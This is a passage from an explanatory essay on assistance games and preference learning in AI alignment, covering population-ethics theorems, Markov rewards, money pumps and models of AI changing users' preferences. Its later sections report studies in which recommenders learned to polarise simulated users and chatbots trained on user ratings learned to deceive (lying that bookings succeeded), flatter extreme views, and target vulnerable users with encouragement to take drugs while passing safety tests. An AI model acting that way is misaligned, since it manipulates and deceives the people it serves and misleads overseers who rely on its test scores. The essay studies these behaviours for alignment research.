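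An interviewer for Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, asked Ruth Chang whether machines would go wrong only in hard cases (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). She compared machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The harm she describes builds up when someone else settles many such choices in a person's life. The comparison doesn't show that a robot makes Ann worse off by picking law for her once, since law is no worse than philosophy.

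### Principles that can't all be true

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. He draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which involves four populations.

1. A small population in which everyone has a wonderful life.
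2. The same people, each slightly better off, plus an enormous crowd whose lives are barely worth living.
3. A population as large as the second, with no inequality, in which everyone is slightly better off than that crowd.
4. A population as large as the third, in which everyone is slightly better off again, though their lives are still barely worth living.

The second population seems no worse than the first, since everyone in the first has gained and the extra people have lives worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because it removes a huge inequality and makes relatively few people worse off. The fourth is better than the third, since everyone is better off. Yet the first seems at least as good as the fourth, because a few wonderful lives are worth at least as much as any number of barely tolerable ones. Together, these judgments imply that the first population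 is better than itself.

A utility function can't rank outcomes in a cycle, so it must break at least one of the four principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't avoid this problem if the result is still a complete ranking. The people who supervise the machine have the same conflicting intuitions, which their choices will reflect.

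He proposes two remedies. The first lets the machine leave some comparisons open. It must leave at least two of the four open, because any three of the principles together imply that the fourth is false. The second gives the machine probabilities over complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one principle, so the probabilities of breaking each of the four must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* steps, that 25% becomes 1/*n*.

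An assistance game already contains something like the second remedy, since the robot has a probability distribution over θ. But if the robot maximises the average over that distribution, it returns to a single complete ranking and breaks one of the principles every time. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as acting only when one option is more likely to be best than the next by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision.

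Few assistants will have to choose between whole populations. The theorem is also about what is good for a population, which is only one of the things a person might care about. Eckersley replies that systems for rationing medical care already make small versions of these choices when they trade the length of some people's lives against the quality of others'.

### Promises and other concerns about the past

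Assistance games also represent what a person wants as a reward for each step of behaviour. Suppose Ann has promised to phone her mother on Sunday. If the state includes only the day and where Ann is, Sunday evening is the same state whether or not she promised, so the reward for phoning must also be the same.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. In one of their examples, an agent with two states and two actions must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose that Ann wants one coffee and one tea a day, in either order, and that the reward depends only on the time of day and the drink. Coffee then tea and tea then coffee must both earn the maximum total reward. Two coffees and two teas use the same four rewards, paired differently, so their totals add up to twice the maximum. Since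 neither total can exceed the maximum, both must equal it. Any reward function that makes Ann's two acceptable days optimal therefore also makes it optimal to drink coffee twice.

Designers can solve this by adding the morning's drink to the state or, in the earlier example, the promise. But each yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of possible states, so twenty such facts multiply it by about a million. Abel and colleagues studied only rewards that don't depend on history, partly because learning becomes so hard when they do.

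They also tested randomly generated tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function. Real concerns aren't random, so we can't infer from this how often the problem would arise with people. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the 2021 theorem rests on counterexamples and doesn't give general conditions for when a task is expressible, though later papers give conditions for particular kinds of task.

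This problem is less serious for assistance games than incompleteness, because their definition allows the state to include anything. A utility function over whole histories could also represent a promise. But Tan and colleagues note that such a function makes preferences harder to infer, because it allows even more explanations like the one in which self-satisfied Ann wants only to do whatever she does.

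### The reasons behind a ranking

Even a complete ranking that accounts for the past leaves out why one option is better than another. Philosophers call "good" and "preferable" thin concepts because they evaluate something without describing it. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, both evaluate and describe. Someone who calls a breakfast healthy is recommending it and also describing what it does to the body.

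The difference between knowing what someone prefers and knowing why matters when a robot encounters a new option. Suppose Ann chooses bran cereal over a chocolate doughnut. A robot that records only this ranking can't tell whether she would like porridge. If it knows that she chose the cereal for her health, it can make a sensible guess.

Tan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. For example, Ann is choosing between cereal and a doughnut for breakfast. She first evaluates them separately for health and taste, and finds that the cereal is healthier and the doughnut is tastier. She then tries to commensurate the two values, meaning that she tries to combine them into an overall ranking. The result depends on the context. If her doctor has just warned her about sugar, health may count for more and the cereal comes first. On an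 ordinary morning she may find no answer, and the model leaves the two foods unranked. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has, and if she has none, she may take either.

A utility function could treat health and taste as two features and add them up with weights. Tan and colleagues object that this assumes a person can always trade one value against the other. They also doubt that every value is a feature that a machine can observe directly. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

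The three-stage model describes Ann's breakfast better than a weighted sum does, but it is harder to learn from behaviour. If she eats the cereal, she may have ranked it first or picked it from an unranked pair. A robot has to infer both her evaluations and how she combines them, so the same choice has even more possible explanations than Armstrong and Mindermann considered. Tan and colleagues accept that choices may provide too little information. They suggest taking approximate meanings of concepts such as "healthy" from language models, which learn how people use the words, and building those meanings into a more structured model of the person.

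Alignment research has mostly relied on the simpler approach. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. The review builds on Tan and colleagues' critique, so it isn't an independent argument for their view, but it suggests that the practice they criticise is common.

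### Can someone exploit a person with incomplete preferences?

The main defence of utility functions is that anyone without one can be exploited. Such arguments are called coherence arguments, and the usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with a sure loss.

Suppose Ann has an offer of the legal job with the extra $1,000 (A+). A recruiter offers to exchange it for the philosophy job (B). She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers to exchange B for the legal job without the extra money (A). She has no preference here either, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the same legal job she started with and $1,000 less.

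Ann is willing to make these trades, but nothing forces her to. Someone whose preferences run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, would want to make each one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who gave the fullest version of the argument in 2022, therefore needs further principles of rationality. One of them, decision-tree separability, holds roughly that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on the options still available. When Ann holds B, she can no longer get A+, so the fact that she once had it can't count against accepting A. Each trade is then permissible, and Gustafsson blames the resulting loss on the gaps in her preferences. He then uses completeness to derive the other axioms of expected utility theory, so those derivations also depend on this argument.

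Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, replied in 2023 that an agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. When Ann accepts B, she turns down A+. A is worse than A+, so she refuses the second trade and keeps B, which is no worse than what she started with. Sami Petersen developed this into a formal rule that year and argued that agents with incomplete preferences who follow it are safe from money pumps.

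Under the rule, two people who hold B and have the same preferences may respond differently to an offer of A, because only one of them once held A+. Gustafsson's principle forbids this. But it isn't obviously irrational to let the past affect a choice, and people do so whenever they keep a promise. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires, since his question is whether advanced AI systems will obey the axioms. Tan and colleagues, however, conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness. They report that many decision theorists ask only that a person's preferences could be extended into a complete and coherent ranking.

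Even if Gustafsson is right that Ann ought to fill the gaps in her preferences, she may not have done so. His argument therefore doesn't justify assuming that she has a utility function. It also doesn't determine how a robot should fill the gaps for her, because ranking either law or philosophy first would protect her from the recruiter.

The argument might still apply to the robot. Many alignment researchers concluded from similar arguments that any superintelligent machine must maximise utility. Rohin Shah, who rejects that conclusion, and the philosopher Adam Bales have pointed out that it predicts very little. For example, a machine that never does anything maximises a utility function that gives its highest value to doing nothing. To predict something more specific, such as that a machine will resist being switched off, researchers must add assumptions about its utility function. Bales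 also argues that behaving as a utility maximiser can have disadvantages and brings limited benefits, so advanced systems may have little reason to do it.

### When is a utility function good enough?

Defenders of utility functions can accept these points and still use the functions as approximations. The critics largely agree for narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues think people are usually willing to trade off their values within a single context, so a utility function can represent their preferences there. Spizzirri says a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

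A narrow task can still involve hard choices. In the original assistance game, the human trades paperclips against staples at a fixed rate, as someone running an office plausibly would. Hiring is also a narrow task, but in her Oxford talk Chang used it as an example of a choice that trades productivity against reliability and moral goodness. A utility function is safest as an approximation when people have already settled how to trade off the things they care about, and they may not have done so even for a narrow task.

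Where they haven't, a robot can use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. If the robot ranks one career over another only when both functions in the table above agree, it gets Ann's judgments right. Law plus $1,000 scores higher than law on both functions, and neither legal career scores higher than philosophy on both. If a much larger raise added 5 to law's scores, making them 17 and 13, law would beat philosophy on both, as it should. To use this method, the robot has to treat both functions as part of what Ann values and stop expecting evidence to eliminate one of them.

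Similarly, vector-valued rewards give an option a separate number for each value, such as income or interest. Spizzirri argues that such methods only postpone the problem, because when the robot acts, it must still apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody can answer every question. Chang objects that partial orders don't distinguish options that are on a par from options that can't be compared.

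Spizzirri's objection has less force when a choice doesn't matter much. If Ann has no preference between cereal and a doughnut, a robot that picks at random does her no harm, and it doesn't steadily push her towards one of them as a robot with hidden weights would. If she is choosing a career, the robot can set out the options and let her decide. But it needs some way to tell which choices are important enough to leave to her, and a partial order doesn't provide one.

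## Why would an assistant change the preferences it is meant to serve?

The standard assistance game assumes that what the human wants never changes, but people do change their minds, and an assistant they talk to every day can influence how. If the assistant's score depends on a person's satisfaction, changing what that person wants may be easier than providing it.

Russell raised this problem in *Human Compatible* when he discussed recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote his explanation that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to get more reward. This can happen without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions lead to more reward, and a user with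 narrow, predictable tastes is easier to supply with things to click on. Ashton and Franklin add that if users end up satisfied, nobody can tell whether the system served them well or changed them to make them easy to serve.

A personal assistant could also change the preferences it is meant to serve. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. She would then eat badly and feel fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

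### A model in which preferences can change

Alice's case comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which gives the problem a formal model called a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Russell and Anca Dragan, who had both helped to devise the assistance game, co-wrote the paper.

Instead of one reward function, a DR-MDP has a set of them, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in. At each step, the current state of the world, the person's current θ and the AI's action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the next θ:

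$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each reward function $R_\theta$ can score any step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. People think about themselves this way too. For example, when Ann is sober, she can have firm views about whether anyone should give her the car keys when she is drunk.

The cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues mostly accept that someone who learns a new fact, or has just eaten, hasn't changed her preferences. But existing methods for learning rewards don't separate preferences from these other influences, so the learned reward function will change anyway.

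A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to decide which reward functions count, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the AI's policy with a policy of doing nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person would go through if the AI did nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the person.

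This definition is broad enough to include both good teaching and side effects. If a designer rewarded a system only for acting randomly, and random actions happened to change people's preferences, the objective would create an influence incentive even though the reward did not depend on people. The definition also requires specifying what doing nothing means, which is hard for a video site that has to show something. Researchers who study social media have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and these baselines can lead to different answers.

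### The conspiracy example

Suppose an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them to him makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook. Bob's two reward functions give these scores for each step:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
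| Bob's altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

One natural objective is to score each step by the preferences that Bob has at that step, and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

*H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

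Showing Bob the first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because he still has his original preferences. Each later one gives a reward of 100, because his preferences have changed by then.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon reaches three steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The case is normatively ambiguous because three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300 by his original preferences but +300 by his altered ones. By the altered preferences, three steps of doing nothing are worth −300.

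A defender of real-time reward could say that the numbers are wrong. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his original score for the first exposure should be low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh that, and the original Bob could respond in turn, without end. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs.

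That assumption can favor influence that a person never wants. In another of their examples, a person originally assigns 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence puts her in a state in which she assigns 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers to be left alone in both states, by the same margin. But over ten steps, leaving her alone gives a total real-time reward of only 50, while influencing her nine times and stopping at the last step gives 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The second total is higher because she assigns larger numbers to both options once she has been influenced.

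### Why keeping to the original preferences is no cure

An obvious remedy is to score everything by the preferences that the person had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A developer would be using something like it if they learned a user's reward function once and then trained an assistant to maximise that function over long conversations.

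Initial reward protects Bob if the system starts interacting with him before he has seen any conspiracy theories. If it starts afterwards, his initial preferences are the altered ones, so the best policy by that measure is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would return to his original outlook if left alone. If he recovered by chance and wanted no more of them, the system would convert him again despite his objection. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because he will say he wants to stay in the altered state as long as the system keeps him there.

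Lock-in could also affect a therapy chatbot. If a patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, though he might have questioned them later.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also lead people away from the preferences it is meant to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, and each step of that life will be worth −10 to him. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep urging him to write. This would be true however large the penalty was, because the calculation ignores his later reward function.

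An assistant that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob but would leave the other man alone. Maximizing initial reward instead leaves the original Bob alone but makes the other man a miserable poet, so neither objective is simply a more cautious version of the other.

A cooking game shows both problems with a robot helper. The player gets points for finished dishes and also enjoys some jobs more than others. At first she enjoys only carrying plates, but people come to like what they do. Her enjoyment of carrying onions is measured from 0 to 1, and each onion she delivers moves it halfway to 1, so it rises from 0 to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, so a player who loves carrying onions has more to enjoy than one who loves only carrying plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until she carries onions and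 learns to like it, while a robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep her away from the onions in case she does. The game is a thought experiment, but it needs only a simple and plausible rule about how tastes develop.

Carroll and colleagues also examine six other objectives and find that each either permits unwelcome influence or can leave the assistant with few permitted actions.

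### How far ahead the system plans

In the conspiracy example, a system with a horizon of two steps leaves Bob alone, which suggests that a short horizon is an easy fix. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports part of this reasoning for simple cases in which the person has two possible reward functions, nothing happens by chance, and the change from one reward function to the other is permanent.

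The theorem compares two long-run averages of reward per step. One is the highest the system can reach without ever changing the person, scored by her original preferences. The other is what some policy can achieve after changing her, scored by her new preferences. If the second average is higher and the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

Changing her can raise the system's total score because the loss happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the arithmetic is similar. The first exposure scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later one scores 90 points more, so two later exposures are enough to make up for the loss.

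The theorem applies only if the assistant can change the person in a way that makes them easier to please. It can't do this with the poet, so the theorem doesn't imply that every assistant will manipulate people. Where such a change is possible, a system that plans far enough ahead will make it unless better service would make the person at least as easy to please without it.

Shortening the horizon has three effects, and they don't all point the same way.

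- It limits what the system can learn to do. If a form of influence takes 20 steps, a system that trains in episodes of 10 steps can never carry it out.
- It can make influence not worth the cost, as it does for Bob.
- It can hide the costs of influence that come later.

Clickbait is an example of the last effect. A misleading headline gets a click but leaves the user disillusioned with the site, which lowers the reward the system can get from later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait for a user who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the system accounts for the later loss and recommends proper news until the horizon is nearly over. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a system learn to make people addicted to the site, which takes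 more steps than a misleading headline.

Even for a single kind of influence, lengthening and shortening the horizon may both be unsafe. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Over five steps, influence earns 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over six steps, influence earns 10 and doing nothing earns 6. Influence remains the better choice up to a horizon of 15, so a designer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem. They also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect anything like it in practice.

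A designer may also misjudge how far ahead a system plans. Some recommenders pick each item separately, which looks like a horizon of one step, but they pick the item they predict will lead to the longest viewing session. If developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it approaches the policy that a system with a long horizon would have learned. Real recommenders are more complicated than this, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much the complications weaken the effect.

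### Steering people towards easy requests

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the situation a person is in, without changing their preferences about any given situation. Suppose a programming assistant scores 1 point per step on hard requests and 5 on easy ones, because users are more often happy with its results on easy requests. Over ten steps of hard requests, it scores 10. If it spends the first step steering the user towards easy requests, scoring nothing, it scores 5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 45.

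The user may be pleased with all nine answers and still be worse off, because she needed help with the hard problem. Her ratings compared good and bad answers to the request in front of her. The assistant's objective treats them as amounts on a single scale, and so infers a preference for easy problems over hard ones that the ratings never implied.

Tan and colleagues suggest designing tool-like AI systems with "locally coherent" preferences that no utility function can represent. In this example, the assistant would rank the ways of handling a hard request and, separately, the ways of handling an easy one, but it would have no preference between the two situations. It couldn't then count 45 points from easy requests as better than 10 from hard ones, so it would gain nothing by steering. Such incomplete preferences make a robot's task harder when the person it serves has them, but here the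 designer would deliberately build them into the robot.

Tan and colleagues offer this as a direction for research, and much of the engineering remains to be done. For example, someone has to decide where one context ends and another begins. If a user asks the assistant to fix a fault and the assistant persuades her to accept a workaround, it is unclear whether the assistant has moved her into a new context.

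Training is also a problem because ordinary reinforcement learning adds all the rewards together, which teaches the system to make the comparison the designer wanted to leave out. Developers could train it separately in each context, with no reward carrying over, but it would then be hard to teach it to help with a project that spans several contexts.

A gap in the assistant's preferences also gives it no reason to avoid steering the user. If it has no preference between the two situations, it may move her from one to the other by accident or as a side effect of something else. The designer would need to add a rule requiring the assistant to leave the choice to the user unless she has asked for help choosing.

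### Does uncertainty remove the incentive?

Defenders of assistance games could say that these examples involve machines that maximise a known score, the design that assistance games were meant to replace. A robot that is unsure what Bob wants should be more careful with him.

In the standard assistance game, the robot has no incentive to influence the human's preferences, but only because the game defines those preferences, θ, as fixed. The important question is how such a robot would behave with a person whose preferences change.

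Suppose a robot starts out 90% confident that Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and uses the scores in the table. Showing him one has an expected score of 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = −80, and doing nothing has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so the robot does nothing. Then a friend sends Bob some videos that convert him, and he asks the robot for more. The robot assumes that Bob's preferences never change. It expects him to make this request 95% of the time if he likes conspiracy theories, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if he dislikes them. By Bayes' rule, it is now 68% confident that he has liked them all along. Showing him more now has an expected score of about 36, and doing nothing about −65, so the robot shows him more.

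This robot never planned to change Bob, but by doing what he asked, it keeps him from going back to his original outlook, as he would have if it had done nothing. Its model treats a change in what he wants as evidence about what he always wanted. Ashton and Franklin object on related grounds to Russell's principle that machines should learn preferences from behaviour, because what people do also shapes what they come to prefer, and an assistant affects what they do.

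The designers could let θ change and tell the robot that it can. They would then have to choose which θ scores each step, and if they choose real-time reward, the incentive comes back. Uncertainty about how Bob will react only lengthens the horizon needed for it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a single conspiracy theory will convert him, and that otherwise nothing will. By trying one, the robot loses 110 in reward compared with doing nothing. If it works, the robot gains 90 at each later step, and if it fails, the robot can stop. The average gain is 9 per later step, so trying one increases expected total reward once the horizon reaches 14 steps.

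The off switch doesn't reliably help either, because Bob may not judge the plan by the reward the robot is maximising. Over three steps, the plan to convert Bob is worth 100 under real-time reward but −300 to the original Bob, who would stop it. The robot can predict this and still score more by going ahead. If it asks him after the first step, he will tell it to carry on.

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change which one the person has. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when the AI has nothing left to learn about what the person wants in each state.

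The best defence of the assistance game is to make θ describe something deeper than Bob's current tastes, such as his preferences over whole lives, including which changes in himself he would welcome. θ could then stay fixed while his tastes changed, and the robot could be uncertain about it in the usual way. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always formally possible. Once someone has chosen how to score a person's whole history, an ordinary decision process with one reward function can represent that choice, provided its states record the history.

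They doubt, however, that anyone could learn such a reward function, or that people have one. The robot would have to correct for every bias and change of mind in what Bob says and does, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it can't work out how from his behaviour alone. Otherwise, Bob would have to answer from an ideal state, fully informed and impartial, that nobody reaches. In practice, he answers with the preferences he has at the time, which the robot may already have influenced.

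## Have AI systems been observed to change what people want?

The DR-MDP paper derives influence incentives from the arithmetic of rewards. To test whether systems act on these incentives, researchers have studied simulated users, language models trained on simulated ratings, and real people. None of the studies below shows a deployed system changing what real people want because doing so raised its score, but several show parts of that process.

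Changes in people's beliefs, behaviour or ratings are easy to mistake for changes in their preferences. Suppose that Alice asked her assistant to help her eat healthily and has now used it for a year. If she wrongly believes that crisps are good for her, her beliefs have changed. If she eats more of them while wishing she didn't, her behaviour has changed. If she rates the assistant more highly because it has stopped nagging her, her ratings have changed. If she no longer cares about her health, her preferences have changed, and this is the only one of the four that is a change in what she wants.

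Researchers can record what a person says, does and clicks on, but they have to infer the person's preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. In a simulation, researchers can look the preferences up because they wrote them. The studies that measure preferences most directly therefore use simulated people.

### Simulated users

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. Designers often try to prevent the second by training the system only on immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this still works under population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

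One experiment used a game with no users. At each step, a program either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward. A program trained only on immediate reward should defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did. With population-based training and a large population, programs often learned to cooperate, partly because those that had been cooperating had higher scores when the method selected which programs to keep. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but these programs had learned to give up immediate reward for a later gain even though they were trained only on immediate reward, and a recommender that changed its users would be doing the same.

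Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site where showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. At low accuracy, users' interests drifted less than with ordinary training. One remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

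The researchers had written a rule that made the users' interests drift, so some drift was inevitable. They found that changing the training method, but not the objective, increased it. This supports the DR-MDP paper's warning that designers can misjudge how far ahead a system plans.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender designed to plan ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Under the simulation's rules, showing this user right-wing articles made them more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. This is a much simplified version of a finding that seeing a lot of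 content from the other side can make social media users more polarised.

The recommender learned to exploit this rule. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring his politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed him right-wing articles, which he rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed him left-wing ones, which he now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist articles he already liked. The strategy also appeared with four kinds of user not included in its training.

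The polarising strategy earned the system little more reward than a simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it kept producing the polarising strategy, so a system can learn to influence users even when doing so brings little extra reward.

What changed in these users is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and represent all of them by the chance that a user clicks. A real person who clicked on more left-wing articles after a run of right-wing ones might have new opinions or might just be annoyed.

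### Choosing which changes count as safe

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell propose a way to detect and discourage such shifts before a company releases a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, though deciding which of the predicted changes are bad is harder.

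They picked two ways a user's preferences could develop that they thought relatively safe, and treated large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. In one, the preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommender showed items at random. Random recommendations stand in for an ideal that nobody can observe, in which users have access to everything and decide for themselves how their tastes develop. A recommended item scores well if the user would also have liked it under these safer preferences.

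Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose tastes it moved there. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes away from their starting point and gathered them in one place. A short-sighted recommender did this too, but less. The table gives the total value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

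| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender appears best when the only measure is whether users like what they get, but its choices had slightly negative value by the preferences users started with. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, though a company might disagree.

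The improvement in the lower two rows is partly guaranteed, because the penalised recommenders were trained on those same scores. A more informative result is that the method still worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users, which is closer to what a company could do. But the company would still have to know roughly how users' choices depend on their preferences. The penalty would also count against a recommender that introduced someone to opera and left her loving it, because she didn't love it at the start and probably wouldn't have come to love it after watching random videos. Any such penalty depends on a view about which changes in preferences are legitimate.

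Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. They also designed their simulation so that there was something to gain from manipulating preferences, and they noted that this won't be true in every setting.

### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Recommenders can only choose among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write whatever earns a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The study used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

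| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as to take drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
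| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model, which had safety training, rarely behaved this way except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

Not every therapy user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% did. The text describing these users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them to take drugs, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This still happened without the hints of gullibility, as long as something else in the text distinguished the two groups. The model trained on this population scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity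 as it had before training.

The two remedies tested helped only partly. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it was three quarters of the training data, but it improved some test scores. That is arguably worse than doing nothing, since the scores would reassure a developer who relied on them. The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. Four versions of this filter were tested, and they often reduced the harm, but none was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

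These experiments measured the model's replies and the ratings it received. In the therapy and political settings, the users already had the wishes and opinions that the model learned to support, so it could please them without changing them. The advice setting comes closest to changing someone, because its users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, and went ahead far more often after the model was trained. But this is a change in simulated behaviour, and Williams and colleagues say the way these users gave ratings is unrealistic.

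The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, which leaves little time for the gradual influence that the DR-MDP examples describe. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. The experiments also had no real users. The researchers cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. This is evidence of changed beliefs and ratings in real people, though not of changed preferences.

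### What users of ChatGPT and Claude reward

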